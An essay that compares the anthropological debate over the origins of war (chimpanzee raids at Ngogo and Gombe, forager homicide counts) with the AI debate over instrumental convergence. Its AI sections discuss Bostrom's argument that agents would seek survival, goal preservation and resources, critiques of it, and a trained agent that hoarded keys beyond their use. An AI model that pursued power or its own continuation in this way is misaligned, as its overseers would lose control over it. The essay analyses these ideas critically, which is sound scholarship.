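# What the origins-of-war debate implies about power-seeking in trained AI agents

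## The two debates and what "convergent" means in each

The origins-of-war debate is a long-running dispute among anthropologists, archaeologists and primatologists about when and why humans or their ancestors began to kill members of other groups. Some hold that such killing was part of human evolution long before farming, while others think it is recent and came with settled life, stored food and chiefs. A younger debate, among computer scientists and philosophers, is about whether a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence (AI) system would try to gain power, including power over people, whatever goal it had.

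Evolution comes up in both debates. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that natural selection gave living things their urge to survive and compete, and that language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no such urge because they produce outputs for others and take their goals from users' prompts. Biological comparisons also appear in arguments for the opposite view. Biologists and AI researchers both call certain behaviour "convergent" but mean different things by it, so the shared word makes these comparisons look easier than they are.

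### What counts as war

Glowacki (2024), in *The controversial origins of war and peace*, calls the two camps in the first debate deep rooters and shallow rooters. On the deep-roots view, killing between groups goes back at least to early humans and possibly to before our species existed. Its defenders point to chimpanzees, which raid and kill their neighbours, and to the many hunter-gatherer societies in which ethnographers recorded war. On the shallow-roots view, war is a recent by-product of settlement, storage, hierarchy or outside disruption. Its defenders point to foragers who appear to have had no war, and to bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are and have no reported killings between groups.

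Several scholars take positions in between. Wilson and Glowacki (2017), in *Violent Cousins*, describe Bruce Knauft's proposal that killing between groups followed a U-shaped course, frequent among ancestral apes, infrequent for most of the history of *Homo sapiens*, and common again in more complex societies. *Janus faced* argues that war and peace both have deep roots and evolved together. The debate continues, and Glowacki (2025), in *Robust evidence that mobile hunter-gatherers participated in war*, responds to a paper that Fry, a leading shallow rooter, published the same year.

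Part of the disagreement is about what "war" means. An older military definition reserves the word for fighting with central leadership, a chain of command and advanced equipment. Only recent humans could meet that definition, so anyone who adopts it has ruled out deep roots before looking at any evidence. Scholars who compare species therefore use a minimal definition, coalitionary killing, in which members of one group jointly attack and kill members of another. Weapons, fortifications and multiple victims are optional, and the motive may be revenge, food, mates or rank. Glowacki counts by this standard some ants, wolves, meerkats, banded mongooses, chimpanzees and humans as species that sometimes make war.

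The choice changes how a scholar reads the ground. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, uses a similarly broad definition, organized lethal violence between social groups, and discusses Jebel Sahaba, a burial site some 13,000 to 18,000 years old where the skeletons of adults and children bear the marks of repeated attacks. Under the minimal definition those skeletons are evidence of war before farming. Under the military one they are evidence of something else. Missing evidence shifts its meaning too. Raids and ambushes may leave behind no walls and no specialized weapons, so a scholar who counts raids as war can conclude little from the absence of such things, while a scholar who requires them will take their absence for peace. (Basava adds that Jebel Sahaba may be an exception and no guide to its period.)

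The minimal definition covers both an ambush by three hunters and the Battle of the Somme, so proving that such ambushes are ancient would not show that armies are. Low death rates also don't settle much either way. Glowacki compares coalitionary killing to predation, which can be rare and still shape a species.

### Ancestry and adaptation

A deep rooter can argue from ancestry or from adaptive benefit, and the two arguments need different facts.

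The argument from ancestry uses traits that related species share to infer what their common ancestor was like. Gorillas, chimpanzees and bonobos all walk on four legs, so their common ancestor with humans very probably did too, and walking upright came later. In the case of war, scholars infer from the killing that humans and chimpanzees have in common that their last common ancestor killed too. That ancestor, which lived about 6 to 9 million years ago, was also the ancestor of bonobos, so a scholar who starts from bonobos instead would infer a peaceful ancestor by the same reasoning. Chimpanzees and bonobos also separated only about 1.5 to 2.5 million years ago and already differ sharply in how they treat neighbours, which suggests that such behaviour can change quickly. Glowacki finds the argument weak whichever ape it starts from, and that seems right.

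The argument from adaptation does not depend on a common ancestor. If individuals who took part in killing under certain conditions left more descendants than they would have by acting otherwise, and this remained true for long enough, selection could have produced a readiness to kill in any lineage that met those conditions. Wilson and Glowacki therefore take seriously the possibility that coalitionary killing evolved separately in chimpanzees and humans for similar reasons. Most shallow rooters reject both arguments and see war as a by-product of other things, such as denser populations or new forms of social organization.

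Kelly (2005), an anthropologist, contests the adaptive argument on its own terms. He grants that competition for territory favoured killing among chimpanzees but asks whether it would have done so among early humans. A party of chimpanzees that finds a lone stranger can attack at little risk, but a party of human intruders is in danger even from a single hidden hunter, who knows the ground, has a weapon that kills at a distance, and may strike first and escape. The earliest securely dated weapons of this kind are about 400,000 years old. From then on, Kelly argues, attacking neighbours was usually not worth the risk, and friendship with them was the better choice. His reasoning is careful, but it depends a good deal on one people, the Andaman Islanders of the nineteenth century, and on the premise that foragers of this kind hardly ever attacked camps. Glowacki, however, quotes an ethnography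 of the same islanders that describes dawn raids on sleeping camps.

### Trained agents and instrumental convergence

The AI debate is about agents that nobody programmed step by step. Reinforcement learning, one of the main ways of producing them, is training by trial and error. The agent receives a description of its situation and chooses an action, and the environment or a scoring program returns a number, the reward. Over very many trials the training procedure adjusts the agent's internal parameters so that actions which led to higher reward become more likely in similar situations. What the procedure tries to raise is usually a discounted sum of rewards over time,

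r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Developers also apply reinforcement learning to language models, after those models have learned to predict text. The reward steers the training. Whether the finished agent pursues reward, the task its designers had in mind, or something that merely accompanied both during training is a separate matter.

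The best-known argument that such agents would seek power leaves out training. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, distinguishes an agent's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, from the things it pursues as means. His thesis of instrumental convergence is that certain means would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. More computers would help both an agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi and one that wants to cure a disease. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that most or all of these means count as power, since each adds to what an agent can bring about.

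Bostrom's sentence contains two separate claims about range. Say that a means M helps with a goal G in a situation S when

P(G | M, S) > P(G | not M, S),

that is, when the goal is more likely to come about with the means than without it. One clause of the thesis keeps S fixed and lets G vary. The other keeps G fixed and lets S vary. A means could pass one of these tests and fail the other, and Bostrom himself lists situations in which the case for gathering resources weakens: the agent may lack the technology to gather them cheaply, or rivals of equal strength may already hold everything within reach.

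Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals (Goal Realization) from the claim that the agent will pursue it (Goal Pursuit), and argues that the second does not follow from the first. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others. Fears of catastrophe require the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad is right that these are different claims, but his example relies on a person who already has scruples. Whether trained agents would have them is part of the dispute between the two sides.

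### Three senses of "convergent"

In biology, a trait is convergent when separate lineages evolved it independently rather than inheriting it from a shared ancestor. A deep rooter who traces human war back to the last common ancestor with chimpanzees is therefore denying that human and chimpanzee killing are convergent, while one who believes it evolved twice is saying that they are. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees*, a field report from western Tanzania, notes that chimpanzees and hunter-gatherers have similar rates of lethal aggression between groups, but that nobody can know whether the similarity is inherited or convergent. Convergent traits need not be common. *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies* describes warfare as frequent among eusocial animals (those, like ants, that live in colonies with non-breeding workers) but patchy among other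 animals, including non-human primates.

People also call a behaviour convergent when it turns up across many environments, whatever its history. A habit that evolved only once, in a single species, would be convergent in this sense if the species carried it into many habitats. Bostrom's first clause adds another sense, usefulness for many final goals.

An Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) essay on Bostrom's thesis connects the biological and AI uses of "convergent". It compares convergent means to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "good tricks", such as eyesight, which have evolved repeatedly because they are useful almost everywhere. The essay also notes that the comparison is limited, because natural selection has, loosely speaking, one goal across many environments, the survival of genotypes, while Bostrom's thesis covers many goals as well as many environments.

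Guarding a food source shows how much the senses of "convergent" can differ. Ants and chimpanzees both do it, and they are so distantly related that the habit must have arisen separately, which makes it convergent in the biologist's sense.

Guarding food is not convergent across environments, because it benefits animals only where food grows in patches rich enough to fight over and close enough together to patrol. Wilson and Glowacki report that chimpanzees at Kanyawara in Uganda met their neighbours mostly at groves of one abundant fruit tree near the border. If the same fruit grew thinly over the whole forest, no animal would gain by guarding it. Even where food is rich, hostility between neighbours can reduce how much of it a group can use. Kelly calculates that an average Andamanese territory of 16.4 square miles could feed a band of 45 when neighbours were on good terms. Hostility made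 the border too dangerous to use, which left the equivalent of 12 square miles and food for 33.

If the scene stays fixed, with one rich grove and hungry rivals who cannot hit back, and only the goal varies, guarding is convergent over a fair range of goals. An agent has reason to guard the grove whether it wants to feed its young, sell the fruit or boil it down for dye. If the fruit is thinly scattered, guarding serves none of these goals. Even in the rich grove, an agent that wants as many animals as possible to eat the fruit and spread the seeds should leave the grove open. We can't use ants or chimpanzees to test that last case, because selection shaped both to leave descendants.

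### Drives, conditional strategies and means

Two agents can guard the same grove for different reasons, and the difference may show only when conditions change. A drive is a motive to do something for its own sake. An animal with a drive to hold the grove would stay after the last fruit had fallen. A conditional strategy is a disposition to act in a certain way only when cues suggest that doing so will be worthwhile, such as when the fruit smells ripe and there are few rivals. The animal need not understand why those cues matter, and it will respond to them even when they are misleading. An agent that guards as a means has worked out that guarding serves some further goal, and it will stop once it works out that guarding no longer does.

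Theories of war often combine a standing motive with a conditional trigger. Kelly discusses two hypotheses from the primatologist Richard Wrangham, that chimpanzees have a drive to dominate neighbouring communities and that they attack when they have the numbers to do so with impunity. Glowacki writes of an evolved predisposition to use coalitions for violence when conditions are appropriate. So a deep rooter need not believe that people crave war.

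The word "drive" has caused confusion in the AI debate. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who proposed the idea of instrumental convergence before Bostrom, wrote of "basic drives" in AI systems, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom dislikes the term because it suggests the kind of inner urge people feel. He points out that most people file their tax returns because failing to would interfere with much else that they want, and nobody supposes they have a drive to file. He makes the same point about survival, which humans usually value for itself but an artificial agent might value only as a means of completing its task. Heylighen's claim that language models lack an evolved drive for dominance therefore does not refute Bostrom's argument, which requires only that an agent have a goal and some skill in choosing means. Heylighen has a separate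 objection to that argument, based on the limits of computation.

Training can make a means hard to distinguish from a drive. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Collecting keys had been a means of opening chests during training, and the agent kept doing it after it stopped serving that purpose.

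The question connecting the two debates is what the evidence on when apes and foragers kill, dominate or keep the peace implies about trained agents. This includes whether such agents would seek power, for which goals and in which situations, and whether they would do so from a drive, in response to a cue, or because they had worked out that it would help.

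## The case that chimpanzee killing is an evolved strategy

Much of the evidence for the deep-roots view comes from killings by chimpanzees, which researchers have recorded at long-term African field sites since the 1970s. Many of these researchers are adaptationists, who think natural selection favoured males that attacked neighbours when they could do so safely. On this view, killing is a conditional strategy, and the case for it depends heavily on what the conditions are.

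### The imbalance-of-power hypothesis

The most widely accepted adaptationist account is the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, which Joseph Manson and Richard Wrangham put forward in 1991. It starts from the chimpanzee diet, which is mainly fruit. One tree may feed twenty animals while the next feeds two, so members of a community usually travel in separate parties that change in size and membership through the day, a pattern biologists call fission-fusion. Males spend their whole lives in the community where they grew up and form close alliances there, while most females leave at adolescence. Neighbouring communities are hostile to one another. Because each community is scattered, a large party of allied males sometimes comes across a lone stranger.

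*Chimpanzee Raiding*, an encyclopedia entry, describes males on patrol walking quietly into the borderland, often in single file, and stopping to listen or to inspect dung, nests and discarded food. If they meet a party with two or more males, they usually retreat. If they find a lone male, or a mother with an infant, they may stalk and attack, some pinning the victim down while others bite and hit. There are no reports of serious injuries among the attackers.

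Wrangham argues that attackers kill a stranger instead of just driving him off because his community cannot quickly replace him. Males do not move between communities, so his community has to wait for a male infant to grow up. Until then, it has one fewer male for the confrontations that decide who feeds along the border. The killers should win more of these confrontations, and so gain territory, food and eventually offspring. Selection can favor killing if it benefits the killers on average, even though a particular killing may bring them nothing.

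Competition for territory alone cannot explain the killing, since many primates defend territories but few kill. Adaptationists also disagree about what the killers mainly gain. Some emphasise food, some the removal of rivals and some the chance of attracting females, though the evidence that killing attracts females is weak. The entry gives "dominance drive hypothesis" as another name for the idea that killing removes rivals. That name is unfortunate because it suggests that males want dominance for its own sake. They may, but a male who attacks when he has seven companions and turns back from two opponents shows only that he responds to numbers.

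### When an attack pays

Some simple arithmetic shows why numbers matter so much. Let V be what the attackers gain if an attack succeeds, C what they lose if it fails, and p the chance of success, with V and C in the same unit, such as expected offspring. The average payoff is

pV − (1 − p)C

which is above zero only when

p > C/(V + C).

Suppose V is 2 and C is 10, since a dead rival brings a small and delayed benefit while a bad wound may end a male's breeding life. The attackers then gain on average only if p exceeds 10/12, or about 0.83. They would lose 4 on average in an even fight, where p is 0.5, and gain 1.76 if p were 0.98.

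Solving the formula for V gives the smallest gain that makes an attack worthwhile, C(1 − p)/p, which here is 10 at even odds and only about 0.2 when p is 0.98. An almost certain kill can therefore be worthwhile even if the gain is small. Manson and Wrangham accordingly put more weight on low costs than on high benefits, and noted that raids had wiped out only one community for certain, and perhaps a second. Having many allies also reduces C. If C falls from 10 to 1, the threshold for p drops from 0.83 to 0.33.

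These values are invented for illustration, and chimpanzees don't have to do the calculation themselves. Selection could produce much the same behaviour by making males bolder in large parties, as they seem to be. Wilson and Glowacki report that males avoid the edge of their territory unless many of them are together, and that larger parties are more likely to go on patrol. When researchers simulated an intruder's call, males were more likely to call back and approach if their party had more males. In the killings between communities that observers saw or confidently inferred, attackers outnumbered victims by a median of eight to one.

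The formula fits some cases less well. In the Taï Forest in Côte d'Ivoire, very small parties have sometimes attacked larger ones. The primatologist Christophe Boesch and his colleagues suggest that a shortage of fertile females can make an attack worth the danger, which amounts to raising V. That may be right, but the formula can fit any attack if V is raised afterwards, so the explanation needs a separate measure of how scarce females were. The victims are also hard to account for. Of 62 killed by other communities, 32 were infants and only 20 were adult males. Six were adult females, who are potential mates and in some populations take no part in border fights. A strategy of removing rival fighters explains the females' deaths poorly, though a strategy of driving competitors away from food might explain them better.

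Most meetings between chimpanzee communities end without bloodshed. The two sides usually shout at each other across hundreds of metres of forest, and at Taï only about four in a thousand meetings involved a killing. Still, *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, a review of the costs and benefits of group conflict, puts deaths from such conflict at 69 to 287 per 100,000 animals a year.

### Testing the effect of people

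Some critics think the researchers helped cause the violence. Early short visits to wild chimpanzees had suggested peaceful communities with open membership. Reports of patrols and killings then came from Gombe and Mahale in Tanzania, where researchers had put out food to bring the animals into view. In 1991 Margaret Power argued that the frustration of restricted feeding had changed the chimpanzees' whole way of life. Other critics also blamed logging, hunting, disease and the loss of forest to farms.

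Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, compared this explanation with the adaptationist one using five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee and 4 bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees (58 observed, 41 inferred from good evidence and 53 suspected) and one suspected killing by bonobos. Males made up 92% of the attackers and 73% of the victims.

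The team used three measures of human impact: whether researchers had fed the animals, how large the protected area was, and how disturbed the site was. Each site's director rated the disturbance without knowing the other directors' scores. If people caused the killing, communities more affected by humans should have killed more. On the adaptationist view, killing should instead have depended on factors such as the number of males and population density. The team fitted statistical models based on each explanation and compared how well they accounted for the differences between communities. Communities with more males and denser populations killed more, and eastern chimpanzees killed more than western ones. None of the measures of human impact explained the variation.

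The anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson objected that the three measures were too crude, because a large reserve may still have been heavily logged and the effect of feeding chimpanzees depends on how people do it. He also pointed out that four of the seven communities that people had fed were toward the high end for killing. He accepts that chimpanzees sometimes kill their neighbours in competition for food, but thinks that people have usually made the competition intense enough to lead to killing.

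Twenty-two of the researchers answered him in a joint letter, which the science journalist John Horgan published in *Chimp-Violence Researchers Respond to Criticism on Cross-Check*. They wrote that chimpanzees had killed at seven of the eight sites where nobody had ever fed them, and that the two highest rates of killing came from such sites. At Mahale and Gombe, the killing continued long after the feeding stopped. Gombe's baboons had lived alongside the same people for almost as long without ever killing in coalitions. They also argued that competition for food is normal among animals, so a killing that results from it does not show that people were to blame.

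The letter refutes the idea that chimpanzees kill only where people feed them, but it is less decisive against Ferguson's broader claim. A single disturbance score could miss the one event that mattered at a particular site, and with only 18 chimpanzee communities, a rough measure could fail to detect a real effect. The researchers admitted that their index was imperfect but knew of no better one, and Ferguson had not offered an alternative that anyone could test across sites.

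### Ferguson's recount

Ferguson then examined the killings themselves in a further post, which Horgan published as *Anthropologist Finds Flaw in Claim that Chimp Raids Are "Adaptive"*. The joint letter predates this post and so does not answer it. Ferguson reasoned that if chimpanzees kill to weaken rival communities, the killings should leave those communities with fewer males relative to the killers' own. He left out suspected cases and compared the number of males that chimpanzees killed in other communities with the number they killed in their own. He also separated out nine unusually violent years, 1974 to 1977 at Gombe and 2002 to 2006 at Ngogo in Uganda.

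| Males killed | In other communities | In the killers' own community | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weaned males, 417 ordinary years | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Infant males, 417 ordinary years | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| Weaned males, 9 bloody years | 14 | 1 | 13 |
| Infant males, 9 bloody years | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Total, 426 years | 28 | 19 | 9 |

Over 426 years of observation, rival communities lost a net nine males, or one every 47 years. Excluding the nine years of heavy killing, the killers' own communities lost slightly more males than their rivals did. Ferguson concluded that the figures do not support an inborn tendency to kill outsiders whenever the risk is low.

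His subtraction is questionable because killing a neighbour and killing a member of one's own community are different acts, which selection may have favoured or opposed for different reasons. Testing whether killing neighbours is beneficial would require comparing what happens to a community with and without those killings, and deaths inside the community do not show this. The count of infants is also incomplete, because observers did not know the sex of most infants killed in other communities.

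A better point is that the killings were bunched, with 15 of the 32 killings of weaned males happening in nine years, about 2% of the observation time. If males killed whenever they safely could, killings should rise and fall with safe opportunities, and it would be odd for so many opportunities to fall in those nine years. A strategy that also depended on a contested area, or on a neighbour already in decline, would fit better. A count of lone strangers that large parties found and left alone would help decide between these possibilities.

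Part of the dispute is about the word "adaptation". Ferguson accepts that fighting over scarce food is adaptive in a loose sense, as one of many flexible ways an animal gets what it needs. He denies Wrangham's claim that selection shaped a specific readiness to kill outsiders when attackers can do so at little risk to themselves, even if nothing is immediately at stake. Evidence that killing can benefit the killers supports both views, but evidence that males kill without a pressing need for food or territory would favour Wrangham's.

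### What the killers gained at Ngogo

In their reply to Ferguson, Wilson and his colleagues conceded that a full answer would require data on reproduction. Researchers at Gombe had found that females gave birth at shorter intervals when the territory was larger, but had not linked the territory's size to killings. Wood, Watts and colleagues made that link at Ngogo, in Kibale National Park, in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (2025). Five of Ferguson's bloody years were at Ngogo.

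Between 1998 and 2008 the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, 13 of them in an area to the northeast. In 2009 they moved into that area and enlarged their territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%. Wood and his colleagues compared the three years before the expansion with a three-year period that began eight months after it, to allow for pregnancy. Births rose from 15 to 37. The chance that an infant would die before age three fell from 41% to 8%. A female who lived to 50 could expect 2.2 of her young to survive to age three under the earlier conditions and 7.4 under the later ones.

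The increase in births remained after the team allowed for age, so it was not simply due to having more females of breeding age. Females were about 2.3 times as likely to give birth in a given year as before the expansion, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 4.0. Fewer infants were dying, so the extra births were not replacing lost infants. An earlier study had found a long-term increase in the fruit supply at Ngogo, so the team also compared the share of trees bearing fruit in each of the 36 months before and the 36 months after the expansion. The share was no higher afterwards. Access to more trees, with fewer competitors for each, therefore seems a likelier cause than better harvests. The weakened neighbours may also have killed fewer Ngogo infants.

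This is one before-and-after comparison in one community. Disease or bad luck in the earlier years could have produced some of the difference, and tracking a nearby community over the same period would have helped to rule that out. With only 15 births before the expansion, a few more or fewer deaths would change the 41% considerably. The effect is large and in the direction adaptationists expected, but its exact size is uncertain.

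Selection could favour joining attacks even though all the males at Ngogo shared in the new territory, including any who had left the danger to others. When eight males attack one, each attacker faces little risk, and Wilson and Glowacki cite evidence from Ngogo that males who patrolled more also mated more. Males of the community also fathered all the young born there, so the gains did not go to outsiders.

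### The Ngogo split

The same community later split into two groups, and the conflict between them became lethal. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the split using 30 years of observations. For two decades, members had moved freely between loose clusters. On 24 June 2015, chimpanzees from the western cluster heard or met those from the central cluster and, instead of mingling, ran away while the central chimpanzees chased them. The clusters then avoided each other for six weeks. By 2018 they were separate groups with a border through the middle of the old territory.

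Between 2018 and 2024, the Western group attacked the Central group 24 times and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. The toll may be higher, since Sciency Thoughts' *Lethal conflict during the fission of a Chimpanzee group* (2026) reports that another 14 adult and adolescent males disappeared from the Central group between 2021 and 2024 without showing signs of illness. Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) puts the known deaths at about 3,376 per 100,000 animals a year, more than 30 times the median for other chimpanzee populations.

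The smaller Western group did the killing, which is compatible with the imbalance-of-power hypothesis because the hypothesis concerns the numbers present at an attack. In 2018 the Western group had 10 males over the age of 12 and the Central group had 30, but members of a large community are often nearly alone. *Why chimp friends turned into foes in an unprecedented 'civil war'* (Larson, 2026) describes how a patrol of about 13 came upon a male named Basie at dusk and ten of them attacked him. The case does challenge the assumption that the larger community will win. Sandel and his colleagues think that closer bonds among the Western males more than made up for their smaller numbers.

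Some of the victims had fed, groomed and patrolled with their killers for years. Males evidently treat group membership as changeable and direct their hostility accordingly. Genetic evidence suggests that communities split only about once every 500 years, so selection is unlikely to have shaped a special response to splits. More probably, the males turned an older response to outsiders on their former companions.

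Researchers do not know why the community broke up. With almost 200 members, it may have been too large for males to stay on good terms with all the others, and it may have strained even a plentiful food supply in some seasons. Five adult males and a female died in 2014, and some of those males may have held the clusters together. A new male took the top rank in 2015. The last infant with parents from both clusters was conceived in March 2015, and after that the males on each side had fewer potential mates to compete for. Sandel suspects that food was not short. Michael Wilson, who was not involved in the research, told Mongabay that changing friendships clearly mattered, but he wondered what had changed them and suggested competition for land or rich feeding areas.

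The expansion of 2009 may have contributed. By weakening its neighbours, the community reduced an outside threat that had perhaps kept its males together. Wood and his colleagues measured benefits in the three years after the expansion, but if it also harmed the community much later, a longer comparison might look less favourable.

The split matters to Ferguson's objection because nobody had ever fed these chimpanzees and their forest is well protected. The University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* (2026) concludes that such events are not due to human influence. That goes a little too far, because in 2017 a respiratory disease that came from people killed 25 of the chimpanzees, including one of the last males with ties to both sides. The disease cannot have started the split, which was visible in 2015, but it may have helped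 complete it.

Gombe is the only comparable case. Duke University's *How infighting turns toxic* (2018) describes an analysis of old field records showing that males mixed freely from 1967 to 1970, then drifted into northern and southern groups that met less and less. Over about four years, the northern males apparently killed all six adult males and one adult female of the southern group. But observers did not watch the animals continuously and inferred many of the deaths. They had also been feeding the chimpanzees bananas, so the case remained in dispute, and the better records from Ngogo are therefore very useful.

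Some of the people who know these animals best resist comparisons with human war. Sandel cautions against the phrase "civil war", and Wilson prefers to speak of a group that split and then fought. John Mitani, who has studied the Ngogo chimpanzees since 1995, also disagrees with those who liken the killings to human conflict, according to a November interview, *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?* (Dunn 2026). After an earlier ten-year study of raids at Ngogo, Big Think's *Chimps Who Make War* quoted him as saying it was not at all clear to him that chimpanzee raids and human warfare were similar phenomena. Mitani also co-wrote the Ngogo study that found reproductive benefits from killing, so one can accept that the strategy evolved in chimpanzees and still doubt that it explains war in humans.

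### Killing in other species

Lions and spotted hyenas kill in coalitions, as do the wolves, mongooses and ants on Glowacki's list. Chimpanzees are only distantly related to these animals, and most species in between do not kill this way, so the behaviour almost certainly evolved more than once. Separate lineages are unlikely to have arrived at the same risky behaviour by accident, so this strengthens the argument from adaptation, but not the argument from ancestry.

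The conditions differ across these species. Lions and spotted hyenas hunt and travel in parties that split and merge, much as chimpanzees do, and they defend territories that hold their prey. C in the earlier formula is small for lions because the victim is alone. It is also small for ants, because a worker that does not breed loses no offspring of her own when she dies. A colony can therefore fight battles involving thousands of workers, as Argentine ants do.

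A list of species that kill is a weak test on its own because it leaves out species that meet the conditions and do not kill. Bonobos also form parties of varying size, yet they kill far less. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) does report one death at a meeting between groups. Mountain gorillas, by contrast, usually live in small, stable groups, which should give them few opportunities to kill at little risk to themselves, but observers have seen them make lethal attacks in coalitions. Wilson and Glowacki infer that mental abilities common to many primates may be enough to produce such killing when circumstances make it effective. If so, a species could begin to kill without first evolving a special disposition to do so. That is closer to Ferguson's flexible animal than to one with a built-in rule to kill whenever the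 risk is low.

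## The case that human war is recent and depends on circumstances

Natural selection may have shaped chimpanzees to kill their neighbours while humans began waging war much later and for other reasons. People have lived by hunting and gathering for about 96% of the roughly 300,000 years since *Homo sapiens* evolved, according to What We Owe the Future's *How violent was the pre-agricultural world* (2023), so the dispute about early war is mostly about foragers. Shallow rooters claim that war depends on circumstances that mobile foragers seldom faced, and that those circumstances became common only in the last 10,000 years or so. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the second.

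### Little to seize and room to leave

The foragers that both sides have in mind live in small bands that move camp often, store little food and have no chiefs. *Correlates of conflict resolution across cultures* quotes the anthropologist Richard Lee, known for his work with the !Kung of the Kalahari, as saying that foragers living at very low densities had fewer things to fight over and could "vote with their feet". A family that fell out with its neighbours could camp elsewhere instead of fighting. In *Hunter-gatherers on the best-seller list*, Lee (2014) attacks what he calls the "Bellicose School", writers such as Steven Pinker who think violence was the normal condition of early humans.

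Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, give nine reasons to expect little war among mobile foragers. Most involve a shortage of fighters or of anything worth fighting for. Bands are small, and nobody can order anyone else to fight. People count kin through both parents and often change bands, so an enemy camp would probably contain relatives. The land is too large and its resources too sparse to defend, and neighbours usually ask permission before using it. Foragers have no stored food to steal, and a band on the move cannot easily hold captives.

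In *Warless societies and the origin of war*, Kelly (2000) compares warless with warlike hunter-gatherers and emphasises social organisation. In a society without clans, a murdered man's relatives go after the murderer. Where people belong to clans, the relatives may kill any member of the murderer's clan, so a quarrel between two men can turn into a war.

Ferguson looks for causes of war that the fighters may not mention. In *History, Explanation, and War among the Yanomami*, Ferguson (2015) notes that revenge is the reason tribal people most often give for war, but he thinks collecting such answers never led anthropologists to understand what causes war. He and Lee also object to deep rooters using the Yanomami of the Amazon as a model of early humans, because the Yanomami grow crops and states and colonists had already disrupted their lives.

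All this implies that people who settle down should fight more. Villagers who dry fish for the winter have something worth stealing and cannot easily walk away from it, and a chief can call up fighters. Fry had earlier found that 62% of mobile forager societies had no war, while all mounted forager societies and all "complex" ones (those with ranks and usually permanent settlements) had war. *War Some Conclusions from Anthropology*, a set of slides summarising the shallow-roots position, adds that the earliest signs of war are not very old and appear along with other signs of growing social complexity.

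### A count of 148 killings

Fry and Söderberg wanted to avoid deciding in advance what counts as war, so they recorded individual killings. They started with the standard cross-cultural sample, a set of well-described societies that anthropologists use for comparisons, and used other researchers' published ratings to select the mobile foragers so that their own preferences would not affect the choice. This gave them 21 societies. For each one, they read only the early, high-quality ethnographies already listed as the principal authorities. They noted every killing described, the number of attackers and victims, how they were related, and what the killing was about.

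They found 148 lethal events, some with several victims. Almost half came from one society, the Tiwi of northern Australia.

| Reason for the killing | Tiwi | Other 20 societies | All 21 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Personal disputes | 24 | 50 | 74 |
| Feuds between families | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Executions within the group | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Executions of outsiders | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Disputes between groups | 38 | 12 | 50 |
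| Accidents and starvation cannibalism | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 69 | 79 | 148 |

Disputes between groups account for 34% of the events, or 15% without the Tiwi. Only two events were about borders or resources such as a fruit tree. The personal disputes included men competing over a woman, insults and the theft of honey. Of the 135 events with clear details, 55% had one killer and one victim, and ten of the 21 societies had no killings by two or more people acting together. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most of the events were homicides, a few were feuds and a minority were war. They also argued that the results contradict the idea that humans evolved a tendency to form coalitions and kill their neighbours.

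### How much of it was war

The 34% figure depends on where one draws the line between personal and group conflict. Also counting the seven executions of outsiders gives 57 events, or about 38%, the share that *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life* takes from the same data. Adding the six family feuds gives 63 events, or 43%. Glowacki reports that many scholars would accept the 43% figure, and adds that Hames (2019), in *Pacifying Hunter-Gatherers*, left out unclear cases and got 50.8%.

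These figures are for killings between groups, which need not be coalitionary, because a man can kill an outsider on his own. Only 60 of the 135 clear events involved more than one attacker, so at most 44% were coalitionary, and some of those 60 took place inside a group. However, the economist Samuel Bowles argues in his reply, *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* (2013), that some of the killings counted as personal belong with war. When two men kill a member of another band to avenge a brother, the death has the same effect on the make-up of the population whether anthropologists classify it as revenge or war.

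Bowles's main objection is that Fry and Söderberg measured the wrong thing. Let k be the share of all deaths that are killings, and s the share of killings that take place between groups. The share of all deaths due to conflict between groups is then

w = k × s.

Fry and Söderberg estimated s, but how strongly war affects evolution depends on w. A society with many murders and many raids could have a low s and still lose a large share of its people to raids. Bowles had earlier estimated an average w of 0.14 from 23 archaeological and ethnographic cases. The Tiwi, the only people in both samples, look exceptionally warlike in Fry and Söderberg's count, but only two of the eight living or recent societies in Bowles's sample had a lower w.

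Still, the two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If s were 0.34, a w of 0.14 would require a k of 0.41, meaning that about two in every five deaths were violent. Either Bowles's societies were far more violent than Fry and Söderberg's, or at least one sample is misleading. Bowles's argument could hold with a lower estimate, since he finds that even modest losses in war could have affected the evolution of human social behaviour.

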